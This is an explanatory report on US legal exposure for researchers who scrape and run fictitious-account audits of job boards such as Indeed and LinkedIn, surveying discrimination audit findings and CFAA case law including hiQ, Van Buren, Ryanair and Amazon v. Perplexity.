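# Legal risks for researchers who scrape and audit job boards for discrimination

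## Job boards, audits and the laws involved

A job board is a website that lists vacancies or candidates. Job boards include general sites such as Indeed, professional networks such as LinkedIn, and résumé databases that employers pay to search. US civil rights law prohibits employment discrimination based on race, sex and other protected traits, and some researchers study whether hiring websites treat people equally. They usually work without inside access, either copying what a site publishes or posing as users and recording what the site shows them. Most job boards forbid both practices in their terms of service, and the companies that run them can bring or threaten several legal claims under US law.

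### What a job board holds

Job advertisements are the most visible part of a job board, which also holds job seekers' profiles and résumés. Under Indeed's *Terms of Service* (2026), every listing counts as advertising, and Indeed chooses which ones to display based on what employers pay, how relevant a listing is to the search, and what people have done on the site. Employers can find a job seeker's Indeed profile if it is set to "Searchable". Otherwise, only employers to whom the person has applied or sent a résumé can see it.

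Researchers who study discrimination are interested in the software that connects job seekers with employers. Indeed recommends job advertisements to job seekers and profiles to employers, drawing on résumés, answers to employers' screening questions, past searches and clicks. According to Indeed's *Matched Candidates*, a page for prospective customers, the company searches millions of résumés a day for people who fit a posted job and puts them on the employer's dashboard. LinkedIn, which has more than 1 billion members according to Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data*, does much the same. Its *User Agreement* (2024) allows it to use members' data to recommend jobs to them, recommend them to recruiters, choose which advertisements they see and order the content they are shown. Two people who type the same search into the same site can therefore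 get different vacancies without any easy way of knowing it.

Indeed maintains that it makes no hiring decisions and only applies criteria set by employers, even when it sends automatic rejections to applicants whose screening answers do not meet those criteria. Whatever its legal merit, this position complicates research because an unequal outcome can come from the employer's criteria, the board's own ranking, or the past user behaviour that feeds the ranking.

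Outsiders can see more of this if they have an account. Logged-out access means viewing pages open to anyone, and logged-in access means viewing pages that the site shows only to account holders. Most job advertisements are open to anyone, since employers want people to read them. Profiles are partly open. LinkedIn lets people without an account, whom it calls "Visitors", use some features. According to the State of Indiana's *LinkedIn Public Profile Visibility*, a copy of the company's help text, people who are not signed in see all or part of a member's public profile, depending on that member's settings. Indeed lets employers search for candidates and preview their résumés, but only account holders with a paid subscription can see full résumés and matches or contact candidates. Rankings of candidates are therefore mostly visible only to people who are logged in.

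### Testing a site from the outside

Scraping means using software to copy data from web pages. A program requests a page, saves the parts its author wants and moves on to the next one. Search engines build their indexes this way. Scraping can show what a site displays, such as the jobs it lists and their pay, but on its own it cannot show how the site would have treated a different user.

An audit is a test by outsiders of whether a system treats groups of people differently. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes an experiment from the early 1970s in which pairs of observers, some white and some from an ethnic minority, visited twenty-five apartment houses with advertised vacancies. Every pair told the same backstory, so a difference in the answers they got pointed to ethnicity. In correspondence studies, researchers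 send employers CVs that are identical except for the name, assign the names at random and count the replies. This is ethically problematic because the researchers lie to recruiters, who never agreed to take part and who spend time on applicants who do not exist. Urman and colleagues write that social scientists generally accept the practice, partly because often no other method can document discrimination reliably.

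One reason to test hiring algorithms the same way is that people outside the company can see so little of how they work. Consumer Reports, the consumer advocacy group, gives the example of a woman rejected by a résumé-screening algorithm, who may never learn that it passed a man with similar experience. The group found few rules that make companies disclose how their algorithms work or how often they err. One exception it names is a New York City law that requires a bias audit before anyone uses an automated tool for employment decisions. Companies sometimes hire their own auditors, but then the company decides what the auditor examines. HireVue, which sells video-interview software, publicised an audit that covered one narrow hiring test and left out the rest of its process for evaluating candidates.

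Indeed has data that would help with an audit. It invites job seekers to state their race, gender, age and other traits, and it may use the answers to evaluate its services. Its terms require job seekers to waive, as far as the law allows, any right to see such data about other people. So the company can compare how groups fare on its site, but researchers have to find another way to do so.

Auditors have few ways to test a job board for discrimination. They need the company's permission to read its source code, and the code may reveal little without the data that runs through it. Volunteers can share what they see on their own accounts, but real people differ in dozens of ways, and the auditor may be unable to tell which difference mattered. A fictitious-account test avoids this problem by using invented candidates or employers who differ only in the trait under test, so a consistent difference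 in treatment points to that trait. Consumer Reports, which calls this a "sock puppet audit", notes that the test may need a great many accounts, that the invented accounts can themselves distort what the site shows, and that the company may delete them midway or feed them different results.

Urman and colleagues observe that independent audits of hiring algorithms are rarer than audits of social media, which they attribute largely to outsiders usually having no technical means of reaching the software. Job boards are a partial exception because anyone can read the listings and most people can open an account, and the main obstacle to auditing them is legal.

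### The CFAA and terms of service

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the US federal law against unauthorized computer access. Congress passed the first version in 1984, before the web existed, and rewrote much of it in 1986. According to *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, a summary by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the law punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The first phrase covers entering a computer one has no permission to enter, and the second covers entering a closed part of a computer one may otherwise use. *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for Congress (Berris, 2023), gives the maximum sentence for a first offence of obtaining information as one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage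 or private gain, acted to further another crime or a tort (a civil wrong), or took information worth more than $5,000. Since 1994, a person or company that suffers damage or loss has also been able to sue for compensation and a court order. The harm must fall into one of a few categories, and the likely one for a website is loss, meaning technical costs of at least $5,000 within a year. Berris notes that courts must read the statute the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a lawsuit between two companies can affect what counts as a crime for everyone else.

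A website's terms of service are the contract that its owner says governs its use. LinkedIn and Indeed both tell users that they accept the contract by using the site, with or without an account. Contract law determines whether that binds a visitor who never clicked "agree". LinkedIn's November 2024 terms allow each person one account, in their real name. They forbid false identities, and they forbid any software that scrapes or copies the site, unless LinkedIn has given permission in a separate document such as a research agreement. Indeed permits job seekers to use its site to look for work and related information, and employers to use it for hiring. Permission ends automatically when someone tries to use the site for anything else, which on its face would include studying discrimination. Websites' terms commonly forbid users to record public information, open several accounts or give false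 information. A sound test for discrimination often requires doing these things, according to *Sandvig v. Barr*, the ACLU's page on its lawsuit over such research.

The written bans can cover more than the companies object to. Sarah Wight, a vice president in LinkedIn's legal department, restated the ban on fake accounts in a post quoted by Bloomberg Government, but on scraping she objected only to people who take personal data and use it in ways that members have not agreed to. LinkedIn's contract bans scraping any data. Urman and colleagues report that a representative of one large platform told them it had no objection to academic scraping and kept the ban because of commercial competitors. Another platform told one of the three researchers that collecting its data was fine, but then declined, on its lawyers' advice, to confirm this in writing. A researcher who relies on informal assurances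 has no written permission to point to if the company changes its mind.

### Account closures, lawsuits, prosecutions and letters

A company that objects to a study can close the researcher's accounts without going to court. Indeed reserves the right to disable any account without notice, for any reason or none, and LinkedIn reserves the right to suspend or terminate the accounts of people who breach its agreement. The researcher owes no money and faces no criminal charge as a result, but can't continue a test that depends on those accounts.

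The company can sue the researcher in civil court for breach of contract, under the civil provisions of the CFAA, or on other grounds. If the company wins, the researcher may have to pay damages or obey an injunction (a court order to stop). The contract can also determine where disputes are resolved. LinkedIn's agreement names the courts of California for most disputes outside Europe. Indeed's terms require private arbitration for most disputes with US users, although job seekers have 30 days to opt out.

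A prison sentence requires a prosecution, which only the government can bring. A company can complain to the authorities, but prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Under the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the section of the federal prosecutors' manual on the CFAA, creating fictional accounts on a hiring website might breach the user's contract with the site, but prosecutors will not argue that the breach by itself ended the user's authorization. The policy, which dates from May 2022, gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court and does not affect whether a company may sue.

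A cease-and-desist letter demands that someone stop doing something, usually with a threat to sue. No judge has approved it, and the company may never follow it up, but a recipient who has read it can hardly claim to have thought the company consented. The Department of Justice takes this view too: prosecutors will consider a person unauthorized once they have received and understood an unambiguous written demand to stop that revokes their permission. Continuing the same study after such a letter therefore carries a greater criminal risk than before.

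### A study in two stages

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a large US job board ranks women below equally qualified men when employers search for accountants.

In stage one, the team copies public job advertisements without logging in. Its program visits the board's open search pages every night for a month and saves the title, employer, location, pay and required qualifications of each accounting vacancy. The team collects no profiles of job seekers and gives the site no false information. The advertisements are useful in themselves, and the team also uses them to learn what employers ask of accountants so that it can write believable résumés.

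In stage two, the team creates pairs of fictitious candidates and records how the site ranks them. Each pair has the same degree, years of experience and home town, and differs only in a first name that suggests a man or a woman. The team makes the profiles visible to employers, searches for accountants from an employer account and records each candidate's position. It repeats this with many pairs because a single pair could differ by chance. This requires a more elaborate setup than stage one. A board may require a phone number to verify each account and proof of identity from anyone who opens an employer account, as Indeed may. Real recruiters may also find the fictitious candidates and contact them.

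Although one team carries out both stages for a single purpose, the two raise different legal questions.

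## What audits of hiring sites have measured and found

Researchers have actually carried out both stages of that accountancy study on several job boards, with mixed results. The method predates the web and comes from housing, where US courts had to decide whether someone who only pretends to want a flat can sue a landlord for turning them away.

### Paired testing and the right to sue

In a paired test, two matched people approach the same landlord, as in the apartment-house experiment of the early 1970s, or the same employer. Neither tester wants the flat or the job, so defendants have argued that a rejected tester has lost nothing and lacks the personal injury required for standing to sue in federal court.

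In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a housing tester who is lied to because of her race can sue even if she never meant to rent. A Virginia property company had told Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, that it had no apartments available, but had told a white tester that it did. The Fair Housing Act prohibits lying to "any person" about available housing because of race, so the Court treated the lie itself as Coleman's injury. The white tester couldn't sue on that ground because the company had told the truth in that case.

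The law on job testers is less settled. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), two Black testers had applied for receptionist work at a security company where white testers also applied. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that they could sue under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, even though they would not have taken the job. They could not sue under section 1981, an older civil rights law that protects the right to make contracts, because they had never wanted a contract. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C., had rejected employment testers' claims in 1994. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard a case brought by a woman who checked hotel websites for information that disabled guests need, but it found the case moot and did not decide whether she had standing to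 sue.

All of these cases concern whether a tester can sue, and none decides whether a company can sue the tester. Testers who visited a rental office in 1982 also did not have to accept terms of service first.

Correspondence studies brought the audit method to written applications. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. About 10% of the résumés with white-sounding names received a response, compared with about 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that an audit of matching software can use the same design, with the algorithm in the employer's place.

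### Résumé search and job advertisements, 2014 to 2021

*Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (Chen and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early audit of job boards, examined the search results that recruiters see. The researchers searched Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates. They guessed each candidate's gender from the first name, then tested whether gender predicted rank after controlling for other information visible to recruiters, such as experience, education, willingness to relocate and how well the candidate's current job title matched the search. Women ranked slightly lower than men with similar visible features.

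*The Resume Paradox* (2023) sums this up as men receiving higher rankings, which is right but leaves out half the result. In separate experiments with test résumés, Chen and colleagues found no sign that the sites used gender itself as an input. The gap presumably came from something that goes along with gender. (Christo Wilson, one of the authors, was also a plaintiff in *Sandvig v. Barr*, over further tests he planned with Alan Mislove.)

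*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) describes how Datta and colleagues used a program called AdFisher to study the advertisements that job seekers see. AdFisher ran large numbers of simulated web users, listed half as men and half as women in Google's Ad Settings, sent them to job-related websites and then collected the advertisements they were shown on a news site, usually the Times of India. Advertisements for a career-coaching service that promised salaries above $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. The experiment could not show whether Google, the coaching service or rival advertisers' bids caused the difference. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls the finding only "suggestive of discrimination" for much the same reason.

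Ali and colleagues (2019) posed as advertisers and bought job advertisements on Facebook, requesting the same audience for each and tracking who received them. The actual audience was about 90% male for lumber jobs and about 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. The researchers hadn't requested either split, so Facebook's delivery software must have produced them.

Facebook could still have argued that men and women differ in their qualifications for these jobs. Imana and colleagues, in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), tried to rule this out by comparing advertisements for jobs that need similar skills but employ men and women in different proportions, such as selling cars and selling jewellery. On Facebook, delivery differed by gender more than qualifications could justify. They found no such skew on LinkedIn, but I would not conclude that LinkedIn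 as a whole is free of discrimination, since they tested only its advertisements.

 

Outside researchers have also tested a remedy. Under a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice over housing advertisements, Meta, which owns Facebook, built a system to even out who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports experiments with real advertisements in which the system reduced disparities but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached.

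### Audits published in 2025 and 2026

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) examined the tool recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. They ran identical searches on five consecutive days, stored the rankings and inferred each candidate's gender and race. Minority groups were under-represented near the top in many searches. Some groups' positions also varied more from day to day, which matters if a recruiter returns later to contact someone who ranked well earlier.

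In 2019, LinkedIn published a rule that should limit such gaps. If women make up 40% of the candidates its software retrieves for a search, the first 10 results must include 4 women and the first 11 must include 4 or 5. The rule is based on the retrieved candidates, so it does not help people the search misses. Behzad and colleagues could not see inside the system, and LinkedIn may have changed it since 2019. Their labels are also guesses, so the audit is better evidence that disparities exist than of what causes them.

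Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, came closer to identifying a cause by using fictitious candidates. They created pairs of profiles on China's four largest job boards, identical except for declared gender and a matching name, and recorded the jobs each board recommended. They then used the profiles to apply to the top ten recommendations, repeatedly over six weeks, to see how the lists changed.

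The audit of Chinese job boards found real but small gaps between the jobs recommended to male and female profiles. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less, asked for 0.9% less experience, and had more stereotypically female content in their text, such as requests for patience or beauty. Men and women were shown the same advertisements 87.6% of the time. Most of the difference appeared before the profiles had any activity, and since they differed only in gender, the boards must have been using gender as an input. Chinese law permits this, so the result is limited evidence of what US boards do, but it shows that outsiders can detect the use of a protected trait without seeing any code.

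Other researchers still use job boards to test employers. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from invented graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. For management jobs, callback rates for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men were 18 to 28% below the rate for white men. A Black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five. The gap between Black and white men was 5.1 percentage points in management jobs and 1.7 in office and administrative jobs.

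The authors think discrimination grows where employers rely on subjective judgment. Some of their evidence comes from assigning credentials at random. A sales internship, or a combination of programming and data skills, narrowed the gaps in jobs with easily checked requirements but not in other jobs. The data are about ten years old, though, and predate the use of today's language models in hiring.

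Several recent papers test those models, and they disagree. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compares how language models treated twelve versions of matched résumés. On average, the six male versions took the six best ranks and the six female versions the six worst. The margins were modest, with the best version winning 56% of its comparisons and the worst 44%. But *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking a model to rate candidates instead of ranking them changed the results about as much as the names did. Job boards also add filters, payments and user behaviour that laboratory tests of a model don't include.

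Researchers occasionally get access to real hiring records. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 entries from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Men and women did equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate, just under the 80% that US practitioners treat as a warning sign. Candidates aged 55 and over, an age group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force, were missing altogether. Although the auditor had access to the records, the vendor of the agency's search software disclosed its ranking method to neither the auditor nor the agency.

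### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

Two European equality bodies have relied on tests of Facebook job advertisements run by the campaign group Global Witness. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with a lawyer for one of the complainants, the group took real vacancies from Indeed and advertised them with gender-neutral words and pictures. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) reports that the group limited the audience only to adults in the country being tested and told Facebook to favour people likely to click.

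In an earlier UK test, Global Witness found that 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. The later tests covered six countries. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of those who saw the advertisement for mechanics and women made up 78.6% of those who saw the one for preschool teachers. In the Netherlands, 97% of those who saw an advertisement for a receptionist were women, according to Ekklesia.

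The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, says the Institute accepted the tests as enough to establish a presumption of discrimination. The complainants therefore didn't have to explain how the algorithm worked. To rebut the presumption, Meta had to show that it monitored the algorithm for stereotyping and corrected it, but it failed to do so.

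The Institute's ruling is not legally binding, although a court that later hears the case must consider it, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The Institute found no age discrimination, and Meta disputed that the Netherlands had jurisdiction. France's Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on gender on October 10, 2025 and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Meta told reporters that it disagreed, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

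### What the audits required

| Audit | Account | False information | Automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, résumé search | Yes, as a recruiter | Only in the experiments with test résumés | Yes, to collect rankings |
| Datta and colleagues, AdFisher | No | Yes, the simulated users' gender | Yes, throughout |
| Ali and colleagues; Imana and colleagues | Yes, as an advertiser | No invented job seekers | Not essential |
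| Behzad and colleagues | Yes, as a recruiter | No invented candidates | Yes, at least to label candidates |
| Zhang and Kuhn | Yes, as job seekers | Yes | Electronic data collection |
| Braun and colleagues | Email and voice accounts for replies | Yes | Software generated the résumés; assistants sent them |
| Global Witness | Yes, as an advertiser | No, the vacancies were real | Not essential |
| Galdón-Clavell | No, used the agency's records | No | Not essential |

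Researchers had to log in to do almost all of this work. The audits that required false information also came closest to isolating the effect of gender or race.

### Why audits need scale

Suppose employers reply to 10% of one group of invented applicants and 7% of another, roughly the rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. The researchers want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no real gap, and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a gap of this size if there is one. For two independent groups, the number of applications needed in each is about

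n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The 0.1551 measures how much replies vary by chance, and the 0.0009 is the square of the gap. Each group therefore needs 7.84 × 0.1551 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,350 applications, for a total of 2,700. At ten minutes each, they would take 450 hours.

Detecting a smaller gap takes many more applications. If employers answer 10% of one group and 8.5% of the other, half the original gap, each group needs about 5,850 applications. Sending both candidates to the same employer reduces the number needed, because some employers answer nearly everyone and others answer nobody. If 5% of employers would answer both candidates, about 610 pairs are enough to detect the original gap. But a team that wants separate results for Black women and white women, or for accountants and nurses, needs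 enough applications for each comparison.

This is why researchers use software. Braun and colleagues used a program to generate their résumés, but research assistants still sent them, over two four-month periods. Audits of rankings need fewer applications but far more copying, and 855,000 search results are too many to copy by hand.

Language models also make fictitious users easier to create. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes test accounts operated by a model, each with an assigned age, gender, race, education, location and political outlook. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sets out a test with 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real vacancies. That test runs on language models and needs no website, whereas putting the same number of profiles on a job board would require 48,048 accounts.

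### Objections and replies

An invented profile may be unrealistic. If every résumé from one template shares the same odd combination of degree and internship, employers may be reacting to that combination. Braun and colleagues addressed this by assigning nearly every characteristic independently at random. Names are a weaker part of the method because an employer may not notice what a name is meant to signal. That would usually make the measured gap too small, so it is a poor explanation for the gaps researchers find.

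Employers may also notice the test. Braun and colleagues spaced out their applications so that no advertisement received more than one a day, and most firms had only one vacancy in the study. They acknowledge that some employers may still have detected the test, but cite evidence that detection tends to reduce measured discrimination. Zhang and Kuhn argue that audits of recommendation software are harder for employers to spot and take up almost none of recruiters' time, at least if the profiles never apply for jobs. Their own profiles did apply, because they could not otherwise have learned how a board responds to users' behaviour.

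Rankings of real people are harder to interpret. LinkedIn's relevance score combines estimates of whether a candidate is qualified and whether they will respond to a recruiter. A woman could rank below an equally qualified man because her estimated chance of replying is lower. Whether that is an innocent cause depends on what the estimate is based on, which an outsider can't see. Researchers can control statistically only for the features that the site displays.

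Advertisement tests have a similar problem. Zhang and Kuhn point out that researchers who buy advertisements have little control over the qualifications of the people who see them, even when they choose the jobs as carefully as Imana and colleagues did. Platforms also say they are only showing people what they are likely to click on. The Dutch Institute answered that a company whose software learns from clicks has a duty to check whether the software is learning stereotypes.

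Even with access to internal records, an auditor may not be able to compare equally qualified candidates. The Barcelona records contained no information on candidates' skills, qualifications or work experience, and 24% of them did not include gender. Galdón-Clavell could compare men and women within the same sector or salary band, but could not check whether the women who missed a shortlist were as well qualified as the men who made it. Researchers who invent candidates set their qualifications in advance.

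## When collecting data counts as unauthorized access under federal law

A job board that sues a researcher under the CFAA must prove every element of its claim, so the researcher needs to defeat only one. Under the main provision, the board must show that the researcher intentionally accessed a computer "without authorization" or in excess of it, and obtained information as a result. It must usually also prove the $5,000 loss. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, adds that the computer must be "protected", but this seldom helps a defendant because the term covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce. Even a server abroad can qualify. In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware applied the CFAA to an Irish airline's dispute with a Dutch travel agency because the airline had sold about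 five million flights to US customers in 2023.

How much a ruling helps a researcher depends on which court made it. The Supreme Court's 2021 interpretation of the federal law on unauthorized access applies nationwide. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has decided several of the leading website cases, but its rulings bind only the courts in those states. Those rulings matter a good deal for job boards because LinkedIn's contract requires most disputes to be heard in California. A trial judge's ruling binds no other court, although other judges may find it persuasive.

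### Who accesses the computer

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file, folder or database. A researcher who runs a scraper enters the job board's server in this sense, because the program requests a page and the server sends it. It is less clear who enters a system when one party's software runs on another party's computer.

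*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned whether an AI agent's use of Amazon's store was unauthorized access. Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and repeated this to the company afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send the line of identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it.

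Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge in California granted a preliminary injunction (a court order that applies until the case is decided), reasoning that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal and vacated it on August 4, 2026.

The appeal depended on how the browser works. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never contact them directly. Smith took this description from a brief by EFF, Mozilla and others. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user, rather than Perplexity, had used that tool to enter Amazon's computers. The court also relied on the rule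 of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability, even in civil suits. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

Neither earlier case the parties relied on fit well. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the defendant ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page, and it caused promotional messages to go out to its users' Facebook friends. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable, but it assumed without discussion that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a California district judge held that a browser extension did not access Facebook's computers by passively recording what Facebook sent to people who had installed it. The Assistant, however, also moves around the site.

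McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it only distinguished *Power Ventures* and did not revoke it. The court set other limits as well. It judged Amazon's chances of winning on an early record and sent the case back to the district court. It did not decide whether Perplexity would be accessing Amazon's computers if it exercised more control over the Assistant. It also left Amazon free to bring tort claims and to restrict its users through its terms of service. (Amazon's claim under California's equivalent statute failed for the same reason as its CFAA claim.)

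### AI agents and volunteers' browsers in research

The decision protects the company that makes an agent more than the person who uses one, because the court held that it was Comet's user who accessed the site. A researcher who tells an agent to search a job board is in the same position as that user. If a university team uses a language model to run fifty test accounts, the team is still the one accessing the board, and a judge would go straight to whether it had authorization.

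Running the agent on the university's own server doesn't reduce the legal risk either. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, warns developers that agents carry more risk if they don't relay traffic through the user's computer.

Researchers who work with volunteers can face less risk of an unauthorized access claim, depending on what their software does. Suppose 300 job seekers install an extension that saves the vacancies a board recommends to them as they browse normally. This extension is similar to the one in *BrandTotal*. The researchers receive the data from the volunteers' computers and never contact the board, so the board would struggle to show that they accessed its systems.

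If the extension also runs background searches that the research team wrote, the team can still argue that the volunteers' browsers made every request. But the team chooses these searches, whereas Comet's users chose their own tasks, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether that much control would change the result.

The board could also argue that the researchers are responsible for what their volunteers do. In the Ryanair case, Judge William Bryson allowed the airline to pursue Booking.com for the acts of a hired vendor, on the theory that a defendant can be liable if it "directs, encourages, or induces" someone else's unauthorized access. Recruiting volunteers to run a team's searches looks a lot like directing or encouraging them. But the theory only applies if the volunteers lacked authorization, and a volunteer using a genuine account normally has it.

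The volunteers also take on some risk. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks in a comment on it whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users under the CFAA or on other grounds, a question the Ninth Circuit did not answer.

Asking volunteers for their passwords is riskier. Orin Kerr, a law professor who writes about the CFAA, argued in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that someone who borrows a login has authorization when acting as the account holder's agent, but not when using the account for their own ends. A researcher collecting data for a study would often be using the account for their own ends.

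### Van Buren's gates and public pages

In *Van Buren*, a Georgia police sergeant used his own valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money, which his department's policy forbade. Prosecutors said he had exceeded his authorized access. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, because he had been entitled to use that database, whatever his reasons.

The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, and the same is true of each area within it. The majority rejected the dissent's view that authorization depends on the circumstances. It also pointed out that the government's reading could make it a crime to breach a website's terms, for example by using a pseudonym on Facebook. That reading would clearly have covered an auditor who opens an account in an invented name.

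In a footnote, however, the *Van Buren* Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or policy can too. Most of the later disputes about websites involve this question.

The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) narrowly in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* (2025). A debt-collection company had sued two employees. While one was at home with Covid, the other logged in to her work computer with her permission and emailed her a spreadsheet of passwords. This broke company policy, but the court held that current employees who break workplace computer rules do not violate the CFAA if they have not hacked anything. A job board's users are not its employees, but the same reasoning should help someone with a valid account who breaks the terms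 of service. The case did not involve anyone whose access the company had revoked.

Pages that anyone can read may have no access restriction for a scraper to bypass. hiQ Labs, a data analytics company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers about their staff, including who might soon leave. LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter in 2017 and tried to block its software. hiQ then sued to keep its access.

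In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public profiles was probably not access "without authorization". The court reasoned that, in ordinary language, "authorization" implies that a computer is generally closed and its owner lets some people in. Shutting one visitor out of a page open to everyone else would be called a ban, not a lack of authorization. In *Van Buren*'s terms, a public website has "no gates to lift or lower in the first place". The court also relied on the history of the CFAA, whose 1984 version covered only certain government and financial computers and computers with national security information, none of them open to the public.

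The ruling came at the preliminary-injunction stage, so the court was deciding what was likely, not issuing a final judgment. hiQ later lost to LinkedIn on contract claims, so winning the CFAA argument did not save its business. The CFAA reasoning has still held up well. In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking Holdings Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware adopted it for a site whose operator was trying much harder to keep scrapers out.

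Ryanair publishes its fares on a website that anyone can read. Travel agencies, including Booking.com, used outside vendors to copy the fares with software and then buy tickets for their own customers. Ryanair sent cease-and-desist letters and built a program called Shield, which scored visitors' behaviour and blocked those that looked like bots. It argued that Shield authorized every visitor individually. Judge Bryson disagreed because anyone could visit unless Shield stopped them, which made Shield a way of banning people from a public site. Scraping the public pages was therefore not "without authorization", despite the letters, the terms of use and the blocking.

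The best authority for Ryanair's position was a 2016 decision by an Indiana district judge, which predates both *Van Buren* and *hiQ*. No appeals court had supported that position. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a California district judge reached much the same view as Bryson, finding a "pivotal" difference between a password and a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from software. Researchers who stay logged out are not certain to win everywhere, but they have much the stronger argument on this question.

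### Whether a letter can close a free account

The CFAA treats data behind a login differently from public data, mainly because of *Power Ventures*. In 2008, Facebook sent Power Ventures a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block its access, but the company changed its IP addresses to get around the block and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures could reasonably have believed before the letter that its users' consent was enough, but that every visit after the letter was unauthorized because the company knew Facebook had withdrawn permission. The court added that breaching a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

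In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit treated the two cases as consistent because Power Ventures had collected data from behind Facebook's login, while hiQ had collected data that anyone could see. That left open whether pages behind a login are public or private when anyone with an email address can open a free account, which matters to nearly every audit of a job board.

Bryson had to decide whether "myRyanair", the part of the airline's site where customers pay, was private. Customers could register with an email address and a password, or sign in through Google, Facebook or PayPal. Ryanair checked that the email address worked and refused addresses from domains it associated with travel agencies. Booking.com argued that none of this made the pages private, because a real restriction on access usually involves a list of people the owner has approved in advance, as on a company's internal network.

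Bryson thought that definition too strict and called free accounts "quasi-private". A company that requires an account has more control over whom it admits, particularly if it verifies something about them. A person who lies to get past its checks may have entered without authorization, even if the checks are easy to fool. Bryson concluded that the travel agencies could be liable if they had used the payment page after receiving Ryanair's letters.

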